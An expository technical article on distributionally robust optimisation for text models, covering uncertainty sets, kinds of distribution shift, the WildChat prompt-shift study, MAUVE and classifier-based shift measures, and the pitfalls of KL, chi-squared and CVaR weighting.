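# Defining plausible distribution shifts in text for distributionally robust learning

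## Training against a set of text distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for use on data that may differ from its training data. The ordinary training method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the mean loss over the training examples. DRO instead minimises the loss on the worst distribution in a chosen collection, called the uncertainty set.

The idea comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. It is now applied to large language models. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, observe that small changes in wording, format or language can cause large failures, especially in multi-step reasoning.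 Adding distributionally robust optimization to a standard reinforcement-learning method raised their score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by 4.4 percentage points.

For a newsvendor, demand is a single number, and it is fairly easy to say which demand distributions are close to the observed one. This is harder for text because, as Michel (2021) points out in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, there is no straightforward measure of how far apart two sentences are in meaning, and so none for two distributions of sentences. Researchers have built uncertainty sets for text by reweighting existing texts, altering them, grouping them or generating new ones, and these methods protect against very different shifts.

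### Texts, labels and the average loss

A text task has inputs x (such as film reviews), outputs y (such as "positive" or "negative") and a distribution p(x, y), the probability of each input occurring with each output. In translation, p is high for pairs of sentences that are translations of each other. A language model is a distribution over texts, with no separate labels, and its loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to that text.

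Write ℓ(x, y; θ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ. Average-loss training minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ),

an estimate of the expected loss under p from n training examples. Every example counts once, so a kind of text that fills 1% of the corpus supplies 1% of the weight. A change to the model that lowers the loss by 0.02 on the other 99% is worth more to this objective than one that lowers it by a full point on the rare 1%.

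The clearest measurement of the damage uses perplexity, the standard score for language models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ given the tokens before it) ).

Lower perplexity is better. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives an example with a language of three colour words and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour probability 1/3 has perplexity 3, while one that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has perplexity 1.89. Scores are comparable only between models that tokenize text the same way, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* also cautions.

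Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained a language model on Yelp reviews and measured a perplexity of 32 on such reviews. When reviews made up 10% of the training text and newswire sentences the other 90%, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. Part of this increase would remain with unlimited data. If news and reviews never share a text, a perfect model of the mixture gives each review a tenth of the probability that a perfect model of reviews alone would. This adds log 10, about 2.3 nats (units of natural logarithm), to the loss on the whole review, which is very little per token when the review is long. The rest of the increase has to come from limits of the model and its training, so a much larger model would probably show a smaller gap.

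### The worst-case objective and its guarantee

Let Q be the uncertainty set. DRO solves

min over θ of max over q in Q of E_q[ℓ(x, y; θ)],

where E_q is the expectation when texts and labels come from q. The inner maximisation is the job of the adversary, the part of the training procedure that picks the worst q for the current model. The outer minimisation then adjusts the model against that q.

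The guarantee takes one line. If the test distribution q_test belongs to Q, then

E_q_test[ℓ] ≤ max over q in Q of E_q[ℓ],

because a maximum is at least as large as any value it ranges over. Suppose training ends with a worst-case loss of 1.5. The expected loss is then at most 1.5 on every member of the set, and the modeller need not know in advance which member will turn up. On a distribution outside the set the inequality has no force at all, and the loss there may be 1.6 or 50.

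Even for distributions inside the set, the guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. It covers only the expected loss, so the loss on individual texts may be much higher, and training estimates the expectations from a finite sample. The guarantee also requires finding the true maximum over the set. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) notes that for neural networks, no theorem guarantees that updating the model and adversary together will reach an equilibrium. If the adversary misses the worst distribution, the loss it finds is too low to bound the loss across the set.

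### Turning a shifted distribution into weights

The modeller has texts from p and none from q. A change of weights often gets round this. Since texts are discrete, the expected loss under q is a sum, and multiplying and dividing by p gives

E_q[ℓ] = Σ q(x, y) ℓ = Σ p(x, y) · (q(x, y) / p(x, y)) · ℓ = E_p[w ℓ], with w = q/p.

The weight w is the likelihood ratio. If a corpus of reviews and news stories goes from 10% reviews to 50%, and the distribution of texts within each kind stays the same, every review gets weight 5 and every news story gets weight 0.56. The average weight under p is still 1.

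This step is allowed only if the support of q lies inside the support of p, meaning that p gives nonzero probability to everything that q does. Otherwise the formula divides by zero. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, call this failure support non-coverage. The ratio does not exist, and collecting more data from p does not change that. For example, no weighting of American newswire produces tweets in Nigerian Pidgin. A finite training set is even more restrictive, because weights can only change the emphasis on texts already collected.

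Language models formally relax the restriction. A model that builds text from subword tokens and gives each token some probability assigns a positive probability to practically any string, so the ratio of two such models nearly always exists. It may still be useless, because the ratio for a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Chen and colleagues show that when these factors are independent and identically distributed, the mean squared weight of a sequence equals the mean squared weight of one step raised to the power of the sequence's length. A per-token value of 1.05 becomes about 131 over 100 tokens and about 17,000 over 200, at which point a handful of texts determines the estimate.

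*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) accordingly describes weighting by the exact ratio as valid in theory but unstable in experiments. Two common fixes make the weights less extreme. One raises the ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1. The other replaces the denominator with a mixture of both distributions, (1 − λ)p + λq, which keeps every weight below 1/λ. Both introduce some bias but are more stable.

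Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that loss weights affect a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades over later passes if the network can separate the classes in its training data. This is plausible because a network that fits every example can push all the losses toward zero, whatever their weights. L2 regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) and batch normalisation restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase, when the weights still matter. A DRO method that acts through weights may therefore need early stopping or regularisation to differ much from average-loss training.

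### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution of texts and labels can be factored as the frequency of texts times the frequency of labels given the text, or as the frequency of labels times the frequency of texts given the label. Michel sorts shifts by which factor changes. Subpopulation shift is defined by a different decomposition, into groups.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Likelihood ratio | Example in text |
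|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each text occurs | The label given the text | q(x) / p(x) | A translation system built on news has to translate social media comments |
| Label shift | How often each label occurs | The texts given the label | q(y) / p(y) | After an outage, complaints rise from 10% to 40% of customer mail but read as they always did |
| Concept shift | The label given the text | How often each text occurs | q(y given x) / p(y given x) | A word such as "queer" counts as abuse in one community and as ordinary self-description in another |
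| Subpopulation shift | The shares of the groups | The distribution inside each group | New share / old share, if groups do not overlap | A corpus of mostly American English gives way to mostly British English |

Under covariate shift, the weight depends only on the text (*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, 2026), so unlabelled text from the new source is enough to estimate it. Under label shift, which *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) calls target shift, the weight depends only on the label. In the outage example, each complaint gets a weight of 4 and every other message gets a weight of 0.67.

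The categories of shift overlap. Suppose a toxicity corpus mixes posts from two communities that use a reclaimed slur differently. Changing the proportion of posts from each community is a subpopulation shift, but it also changes the probability that a post containing the slur is abusive, so it is also a concept shift. An uncertainty set that assumes covariate shift would exclude this case.

### KL divergence

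Many uncertainty sets consist of all distributions within some distance of p, and the usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ).

The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is the average, under q, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio q/p. It equals zero when q and p are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A KL set of radius κ contains every q with KL(q‖p) ≤ κ.

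KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If p is 90% news and 10% reviews, and q is half and half, then KL(q‖p) is 0.51 nats and KL(p‖q) is 0.37. The gap can be infinite when the two distributions have different supports. If q is all reviews, KL(q‖p) is log 10, or 2.30 nats, while KL(p‖q) is infinite because q gives no probability to news. If q is instead 90% p and 10% a kind of text that p never produces, KL(q‖p) is infinite and KL(p‖q) is only 0.11. Kuhn and colleagues stress that fixing p as the first or the second argument gives strictly different uncertainty sets. The constraint KL(q‖p) ≤ κ limits the set to reweightings of the training distribution, while KL(p‖q) ≤ κ allows new kinds of text but requires q to give some probability to all the old text.

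When text comes from p, a language model's log-perplexity is the entropy of the text per token, which does not depend on the model, plus the KL divergence from p to the model per token. Training on average loss therefore minimises KL(p‖model), in which a rare topic has a small weight.

### What a set has to satisfy

The set must contain the shifts that will occur, because the guarantee does not apply to shifts outside it. A larger set covers more shifts, but enlarging the set can only raise its worst-case loss, and past some point no model does well on every distribution in it.

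Michel gives the extreme case of a two-class task with a second distribution that has the same texts but flips every label probability. Any classifier's error rates under the two distributions add up to one. If both distributions are in the set, no classifier can have a worst-case error below 50%, and random guessing already achieves 50%. The bound still holds but is no longer useful. Michel therefore requires that some model achieve low loss on the test distribution and on the whole set at once.

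It must also be possible to compute the worst distribution in the set, at least approximately, at every training step. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, list similar properties: a broad range of distributions, consistency with the training distribution, and tractability. In their account, KL-type sets are tractable but cannot include examples outside the training support. Wasserstein sets, which are defined by how far probability has to move between examples, can include them but are hard to optimise over. Common relaxations of Wasserstein sets admit many distributions inconsistent with the data.

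Researchers disagree about whether a set should include distributions that leave the training support. Michel and colleagues count staying inside the support among the appealing properties of KL(q‖p), while Wen and Yang consider it a defect. Both have a point for text, because the region outside the training corpus contains next year's slang but also an enormous amount of nonsense. In *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Li and Jin (2026) warn that real high-dimensional data tend to lie near some lower-dimensional structure, and that an adversary free to move probability anywhere may leave it. In text, grammar and sense are that kind of structure. Staying inside the support doesn't fully prevent nonsense either, since real corpora contain some.

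### A toy corpus

A small invented corpus makes the problem concrete. Some current model has these average losses on it:

| Kind of text | Share of the corpus | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| News | 90% | 1 |
| Reviews | 9% | 2 |
| Garbled text | 1% | 8 |

The average loss is 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 8 = 1.16. Oren and colleagues used a similar example with six sentences from news and reviews, one of which was ungrammatical and very rare.

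Only some reweightings of this corpus are plausible shifts. A company might apply the model to a review site, so it seems fair to prepare for a distribution of only reviews, or for an even split of news and reviews. A faulty web scraper might raise the share of garbled text from 1% to 3%, but hardly anyone would expect half the text to be garbled. Support can't be used to rule out that last shift, because every reweighting of the corpus lies within its support. Losses don't identify the plausible shifts either, since garbled text has the highest loss of the three types of text, and further training would probably improve it the least.

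## How text changes in real use, and how the change is measured

Records of real use give some idea of which shifts are plausible. A company that keeps the texts its model receives can split them by date or by customer and see how the parts differ. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did this for chatbot prompts in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. Their data come from WildChat, a collection of about a million queries to OpenAI models. Users got free access to the models in exchange for letting researchers use their data.

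### Prompts sent to a chatbot

Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 English conversations, reduced each to its first prompt and first response, and split them by time, user and place. For time, they sorted the conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 by date and cut them into 12 equal parts, which they call months. For users, they treated each IP address as one person and formed eight groups by how early people arrived and how many prompts a day they sent. For place, they used nine cities, states and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

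This gave 192 settings, each with a source (the data available for training) and a target (the prompts that arrive later or from elsewhere). In each setting they compared two models fine-tuned, or given their final training, from the same base model. The source model was fine-tuned on source data, and the target model on data from the target side. Both answered the same 100 target prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. They trained 81 source models, one for each combination of 27 distinct source datasets and three base models (two sizes of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3). The study's abstract reports 4.68 million training prompts, but that total includes the same conversations again for every setting and base model.

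| Split | Settings | MAUVE (1 = identical) | Source model lost | Source model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 72 | 0.96 | | | |

MAUVE is a similarity score for two collections of text. Random samples of WildChat score 0.96, so all three splits show a real shift.

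The average loss rate of 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the source model lost, not a drop in accuracy. A model whose answers were all very slightly worse would lose 100% of its comparisons. Two equally good models would lose as often as they win, so a loss rate above zero doesn't by itself show a disadvantage. In the time split, equally good models would each have lost about 41%, so the observed 44% is a fairly small disadvantage. The disadvantage grew with the delay, and one model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons on month 7 and won about 30%.

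The design probably makes the time effect look small. The target model for month 7 trains on months 0 to 7, so half of its data come from the period covered by a source model trained on months 0 to 3. In the user and place splits, the source and target training sets have no such overlap.

The 87% for user groups is harder to explain, since by MAUVE those groups differ less than the months do. Repetition is probably part of the reason. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts and found that heavy users often send templates, one of which turned up several times. A target model that has trained on some copies of a template has an advantage on other copies, even if no prompt appears in both training and evaluation. Some of the 87% may therefore come from the model having learned particular users' habits.

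The same may be true of places. Seegmiller and Preum print two prompts from Massachusetts, which both ask for a "vividly detailed story", and two from Pennsylvania, which both ask for a script about college sports. These similarities look more like the work of a few prolific users than a difference between the states. One Paris prompt is in French, although the data were supposed to be English only. The MAUVE of 0.05 across places probably reflects a mixture of regional differences, individual users and some stray foreign-language text.

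MAUVE also only loosely predicts how much a shift hurts performance. Prompts from Tokyo and California have a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for shifts over time, yet the models trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of their comparisons on California prompts.

### Why samples do not reveal the KL divergence

The KL divergence, which many uncertainty sets use, is hard to estimate from samples of text. Its formula uses the ratio q(x)/p(x) for each text, and a sample contains the texts without their probabilities. Counting gives a decent estimate for single words, but whole texts almost never repeat. Two collections of 1,000 reviews from the same website will have hardly any reviews in common, so a divergence estimated from counts would be infinite even though the source is the same.

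Another option is to train a language model on each collection and compare the probabilities the two models assign. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, point out that a typical evaluation set has only one to ten thousand sentences, too few to train a good model of the language. The estimated difference between the collections would then partly reflect the models' errors.

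McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a lower bound on the KL divergence computed from N samples will rarely exceed ln N if it is reliable for every pair of distributions. For 1,000 texts, ln N is 6.9 nats. No method can avoid this limit without further assumptions.

The proof is short. Suppose we know q completely and have N texts from p. Define a slightly contaminated version of p,

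p̃ = (1 − 1/N) p + (1/N) q.

Since p̃ gives every text at least 1/N of the probability that q gives it, the ratio q/p̃ is never above N, and KL(q‖p̃) is at most ln N. In a sample of N texts from p̃, the chance that none comes from the q part is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4 and is about 37% for N = 1,000. In that case the sample looks exactly like one from p. A reliable method has to allow for the possibility that the sample came from p̃, so it can't return a value above ln N, however large KL(q‖p) is.

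*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for the more common case where both distributions are known only from samples. Differences between text sources can easily exceed this limit. If two sources differ by 0.1 nats per token, texts of 200 tokens differ by 20 nats, and guaranteeing a bound that high would take about 485 million texts. Estimates without a guarantee can still be useful, and McAllester and Stratos propose one themselves.

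### MAUVE

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduces a score designed to compare machine-written text with human text, but the score works on any two collections. Because texts are rarely repeated exactly, the method sorts them into clusters.

1. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its content and style.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings from both collections together, by default into 500 clusters.
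3. Counting the texts in each cluster gives two lists of shares, p and q.
4. For each λ between 0 and 1, the method forms the mixture r = λp + (1 − λ)q and computes KL(q‖r) and KL(p‖r). These are always finite, because r covers everything that p and q cover.
5. Each λ gives a point with coordinates exp(−c·KL(q‖r)) and exp(−c·KL(p‖r)), where c is usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve.

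If the shares of two clusters, news and reviews, change from 90% and 10% to 50% each, the mixture with λ = 0.5 has shares of 70% and 30%. The two divergences are 0.087 and 0.116, which give the point (0.65, 0.56) on a curve that encloses an area of about 0.67. The area is 1 when the shares are identical and 0.004 when the two collections have no cluster in common, so the average area of 0.05 across places in WildChat is close to the minimum.

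The clusters are also MAUVE's main weakness. Pimentel and colleagues show that the KL divergence between two text sources is the sum of the divergence between the cluster shares and the average divergence inside the clusters. MAUVE uses only the shares, so a change that leaves every text in its old cluster does not affect the score. When they deleted every "a", "an" and "the" from a collection of web texts, the cluster-based scores hardly changed. The text without articles even scored as closer to normal human text than the output of GPT-2 XL did. Removing all the common function words, or shuffling the words, did change the scores a lot.

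Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022) say in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* that the score is good for ranking pairs of collections, but that its absolute value depends on the settings and the sample size. They recommend at least 1,000 texts in each collection and warn that the score may miss differences between texts shorter than 256 tokens. Seegmiller and Preum used exactly 1,000 prompts in each collection, and many chatbot prompts are much shorter than 256 tokens, so their ranking of the three splits is more trustworthy than the scores. A MAUVE score also can't be converted directly into the radius of a KL set.

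### Telling two sources apart with a classifier

An older measure, the proxy A-distance, does notice missing articles. As Michel describes it, one trains a classifier to tell which of the two collections a text came from. If ε is its error rate, with equally many texts from each side, the distance is

d = 2(1 − 2ε).

If the classifier can only guess, its error rate is 50% and the distance is 0. An error rate of 10% gives a distance of 1.6, and perfect separation gives 2. The error should be measured on texts the classifier did not train on. Michel cites comparisons from 2019 and 2021 in which this distance predicted fairly well how much a model's performance drops in a new domain.

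Its weakness is that the classifier can use any difference between the sources, even one irrelevant to the task. If one website adds the same footer to every review, the classifier separates the sources perfectly and the distance is 2, though a sentiment model may not be affected. A change from English to Chinese also gives 2, so the measure can't rank large shifts. It is also insensitive to rare new text. If 5% of the new collection is of a kind never seen before and the rest is unchanged, the distance is at most about 0.1, even though those 5% may be exactly the texts on which the model fails.

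Perplexity did worse in the WildChat study. Seegmiller and Preum measured it with the fine-tuned models, and the values were close to those for random splits. They suspect the models' original training covered so much text that few prompts were unfamiliar. The models still lost most of their comparisons. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, note that there is no settled best practice for detecting shifts in data this complex, so using several measures seems sensible for now.

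### A detector that fails on unfamiliar human writing

These measures compare only the texts. The effect on a model has to be tested separately, and the choice of score matters there too. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell human writing from machine writing, using MAGE, a corpus that covers ten domains, such as news, Yelp reviews and Reddit debates, with machine text from 27 language models. They trained on nine domains, tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each domain. The language models stayed the same throughout, so only the domain was new.

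The detector gave 3,019 of 5,000 human-written texts from the held-out domains (60.4%) at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. A teacher or editor who relied on it would wrongly accuse most of these writers of using a machine.

The usual summary score, AUROC, hides most of this because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. AUROC averaged 0.98 on familiar domains and 0.93 on held-out ones, a seemingly mild decline. If human texts get 0.97 and machine texts get 0.99, the order is perfect, but a threshold below 0.97 still flags every human text.

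A stricter test measures how much machine text the detector catches when it is allowed to flag only 1% of human texts. That share fell from 80% on familiar domains to 59% on held-out ones, and to 27% on the news domain XSum. Training on several other benchmarks together did not eliminate this drop. Adapting the detector with ten human and ten machine texts from the new domain, then combining it with the original, raised the average to 69%.

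### Earlier benchmarks

Before there were large public logs of chatbot use, researchers mostly studied text shift by training on one dataset and testing on another. WILDS, a benchmark from 2021, collected shifts from real applications. Its text tasks cover toxic comments, and product reviews by users who don't appear in the training data. GLUE-X and BOSS, both from 2023, paired standard language tasks with other datasets for the same tasks. Seegmiller and Preum cite GLUE-X for performance drops of around 20%.

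Seegmiller and Preum object that this kind of evaluation assumes a shift between the datasets without measuring it. The datasets are also the ones researchers happened to have, so they give little indication of how often such a shift occurs. For this kind of evaluation, researchers now use dated logs such as WildChat for chatbots and held-out domains for detectors. But logs contain no correct answers, so the WildChat results depend on GPT-4o as a judge.

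### What a plausible set has to reproduce

The largest losses in WildChat came with new users and new places, and the detector failed on new domains. Real shifts therefore include people and topics missing from the training data, and reweighting old texts can't add them.

Real shifts can also alter nearly every word of a text. Michel's MTNT dataset uses Reddit comments to test translation systems on such changes. Michel gives the example "#nlproc is actualy f*ing hARD tbh", which combines a hashtag, a typo, a masked swear word, odd capitals and an abbreviation, and found that scrambling or replacing words one by one doesn't cover this variety. In 2018, Google Translate's French version of the sentence meant roughly that #nlproc was "in the process of" something. Chatbot prompts change in a comparable way. In the pairs that Seegmiller and Preum read, later prompts tended to be longer and full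 of formatting instructions. Seegmiller and Preum had picked those pairs to show the contrast, so the typical change is probably smaller.

The link between text and label also changes. Michel gives the example of models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The people hired to write contradictions often added "not" or "never", so models learned to treat those words as signs of contradiction and performed poorly on data without that pattern. Likewise, the reference answer to the same prompt in WildChat may have changed over the year, since the responses come from several OpenAI models. Neither MAUVE nor a classifier run on the texts alone can detect such changes, so detecting them requires at least some labelled examples from the new source.

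## Sets that reweight individual texts

The simplest uncertainty sets keep the training texts and their labels fixed and change only the weight of each text. As before, this weight is w = q/p, and the weights average 1 under p. With no further limit, the adversary would put all the weight on the text with the highest loss. Three common sets prevent this in different ways.

| Set | Limit on the weights | Weights in the worst distribution |
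|---|---|---|
| KL | E_p[w log w] ≤ κ | Proportional to exp(ℓ/τ) |
| Chi-squared | E_p[(w − 1)²] ≤ ρ | Rise linearly with the loss, but never fall below 0 |
| CVaR | w ≤ 1/α for every text | 1/α on the texts with the highest losses, 0 on the rest |

The KL condition is the earlier condition written differently, because KL(q‖p) equals E_p[w log w]. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases.

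### The worst distribution in a KL set

Let q_τ be the distribution with weights proportional to exp(ℓ/τ):

q_τ(x, y) = p(x, y) exp(ℓ(x, y)/τ) / E_p[exp(ℓ/τ)].

The number τ is the temperature, and a lower temperature moves more weight to texts with high loss. Since KL(q‖q_τ) is never negative, rearranging its formula gives, for every q,

E_q[ℓ] ≤ τ KL(q‖p) + τ log E_p[exp(ℓ/τ)],

with equality when q = q_τ. Inside the set, KL(q‖p) is at most κ, so each τ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The lowest of these bounds is the dual form of the problem:

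max over q of E_q[ℓ] = min over τ > 0 of { τκ + τ log E_p[exp(ℓ/τ)] }.

Kuhn and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal for any radius above zero. This turns a search over all distributions in the set into a search over one number.

On the toy corpus with τ = 2, the factor exp(ℓ/τ) is 1.6 for news, 2.7 for reviews and 55 for garbled text. Multiplying these factors by the original shares and rescaling gives about 65% news, 11% reviews and 24% garbled text. This distribution is about 0.57 nats from the corpus, and the model's loss on it is 2.8. At τ = 1, garbled text makes up about 91% of the distribution, which is then 3.9 nats from the corpus.

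### Chi-squared sets and CVaR

For a chi-squared set that is not too large, the worst-case loss has a simple form,

mean loss + √(ρ · variance of the loss),

so training penalises uneven losses as well as high ones. (The formula holds as long as the linear rule gives no text a negative weight.) The toy corpus has a mean loss of 1.16 and a variance of 0.55. A radius of 1 therefore gives a worst-case loss of 1.90, with 10% garbled text.

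The CVaR set has a more intuitive meaning. A distribution q satisfies q ≤ p/α exactly when p is a mixture that contains q with a share of at least α. The set therefore contains every subpopulation of at least that size, whether or not anybody has named it. It follows, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, point out, that CVaR is an upper bound on the loss of each group if α is the share of the smallest one. The dual is

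CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) E_p[max(ℓ − η, 0)] },

where the best η is the loss that separates the worst fraction α from the rest.

At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the toy corpus consists of all the reviews and all the garbled text, so CVaR is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6. At α = 0.02, the worst fiftieth is half reviews and half garbled text, and CVaR is 5.0. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows, in examples with mixed populations, that as α falls, the trained model moves from the average-loss solution towards the one that does best on the worst subpopulation.

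### Neglected text and bad text

The toy corpus had two plausible shifts, an even split of news and reviews (loss 1.5) and reviews alone (loss 2). For each shift, the table gives the smallest set of each kind that contains it, and the worst distribution in that set.

| Shift to cover | Set | Size needed | Garbled text in the worst distribution | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | KL | κ = 0.56 | 24% | 2.8 |
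| Even split | Chi-squared | ρ = 2.1 | 14% | 2.2 |
| Even split | CVaR | α = 0.18 | 6% | 1.9 |
| Reviews alone | KL | κ = 2.4 | 66% | 5.7 |
| Reviews alone | Chi-squared | ρ = 10.1 | 30% | 3.5 |
| Reviews alone | CVaR | α = 0.09 | 11% | 2.7 |

In every row the worst distribution has more garbled text than the 3% a faulty scraper might produce. CVaR comes closest to a reasonable distribution because it caps the growth in the share of garbled text at a factor of 1/α. The KL set has no cap, and its weights grow exponentially with the loss, so they concentrate on texts with extreme losses.

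Loss alone can't distinguish neglected text, such as the reviews, from bad text on which further training would hardly help. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, argue that these sets are overly pessimistic because they tend to include distributions that are extremely hard to learn or unlike any real shift.

Training in small batches makes this worse. About half of all 64-text batches from the toy corpus contain no garbled text. When a batch contains one garbled text, KL weights at τ = 1 give it about 94% of the total weight, so the model learns almost nothing from the other 63. Zhai and colleagues found CVaR and chi-squared training unstable on real data, and traced much of the instability to outliers.

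### Why training may return the ordinary classifier

Classification has a further problem because it is usually measured by accuracy, which corresponds to the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one). In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied sets defined by f-divergences, a family that includes KL and chi-squared. They proved that the worst-case error over such a set ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%.

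With only two possible losses, the adversary can do no better than raise the weight of all wrong answers equally. How far it can raise them depends on the number of mistakes and not on where they occur. For CVaR, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give the formula

worst-case error = min(1, error rate / α).

Suppose one toxicity classifier is wrong on 5% of comments, which are all the comments in a minority dialect, and another is wrong on 6%, spread evenly over all dialects. At α = 0.1 their worst-case errors are 50% and 60%, so the classifier that fails the whole dialect ranks higher under this criterion. If α is 0.05 or less, both have a worst-case error of 100%, so the criterion can't rank them.

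The formula assumes that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, so it does not apply to one that chooses at random among several models. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five models, each 90% accurate, with at most one of them wrong on any given text. At α = 0.1, each model alone has a worst-case error of 100%, while a random choice among the five has a worst-case error of 20%. Choosing at random lowers the expected error on the hardest texts, but two people who submit the same text may get different answers.

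In practice, training uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead of the 0-1 loss. Hu and colleagues have two results for this case:

- Suppose the model can represent any function and training uses the true distribution p instead of a sample. For the common classification losses, DRO then has a solution that predicts the most probable label for every text under p. Average-loss training has the same solution.
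- For a limited model with a single output score and a finite sample, any stationary point of DRO training (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of average-loss training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss penalises large errors more heavily, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

So a real DRO classifier can differ from the ordinary one, but these results give no reason to expect it to be more accurate after a shift. On the 20 Newsgroups dataset, for example, training with the KL set raised the ordinary error from 28.9% to 30.6%.

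The argument depends on training with one loss and testing with another. Hu and colleagues note that it doesn't carry over to regression, where both losses are usually the same, although outliers remain a danger there. The same limit should apply to a language model judged by its log loss. The theorem also doesn't cover accuracy on a specific group, which can change even when the overall error rate doesn't.

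Hu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to how freely the weights can vary. These sets do not require similar texts to have similar weights. They propose giving all texts in a category the same weight, which requires someone to define the categories.

### Letting only the inputs shift

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, tie the weights together without categories. Their adversary may change how often each input occurs but not the probability of a label given the input, so the set contains only covariate shifts. The objective is

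min over θ of max over q(x) ≤ p(x)/α of E_q[r(x)], where r(x) = E[ℓ(x, y; θ) given x].

Marginal DRO applies CVaR to r(x), the average loss on an input x over all the labels it might receive. It reweights only inputs, whereas joint DRO reweights inputs and labels together.

The difference between joint and marginal adversaries matters when annotators disagree. If 70% of annotators would call each comment in a corpus toxic, and each comment has one annotation, the ideal model predicts "toxic" with probability 0.7. Its loss is 0.36 when the annotator agrees and 1.20 when not, or 0.61 on average. A joint CVaR adversary with α = 0.3 can select only the dissenting labels, which gives a loss of 1.20. The model that minimises this criterion predicts 50% for every comment, which is useless. A marginal adversary can't separate a comment from its mix of labels, so the ideal model's worst-case loss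 is 0.61 and that model is still optimal.

Duchi and colleagues make the same point with a regression in which 85% of the data are noisy and the other 15% follow a different pattern without noise. Training on average loss fits the minority poorly. Joint DRO mostly selects noisy points from the majority, whereas marginal DRO selects points with high expected loss and fits a line that works for both groups.

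The difficulty lies in estimating r(x), because most texts occur once, with one label. If the modeller can collect m labels for each of n texts, averaging them works, with an error that shrinks like 1/√min(m, n). Otherwise Duchi and colleagues assume smoothness: the loss and r(x) can change only at a limited rate as x changes, so similar inputs have similar expected losses. The loss on neighbouring texts then helps to estimate r(x). In the version that worked best in their simulations, training minimises R/α + η over θ and η (apart from a small floor on R), where

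R = min over B ≥ 0 of { √( (1/n) Σᵢ max(ℓᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ(Bᵢⱼ − Bⱼᵢ) − η, 0)² ) + (c/n²) Σᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ Bᵢⱼ }.

Bᵢⱼ is the amount of loss moved from text i to text j, and c is the penalty per unit of distance. If a single text is badly predicted but its neighbours are well predicted, its excess loss can move to them with little penalty, so the text has little effect. If a whole region has high losses, the excess would have to move far, so most of it stays. With c = 0, the losses average out and the method becomes average-loss training. With a very high c, no loss moves and the result is a form of joint DRO.

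This should work well against scattered labelling errors. It is less clear that it helps with garbled text, which may well form its own region where every loss is high.

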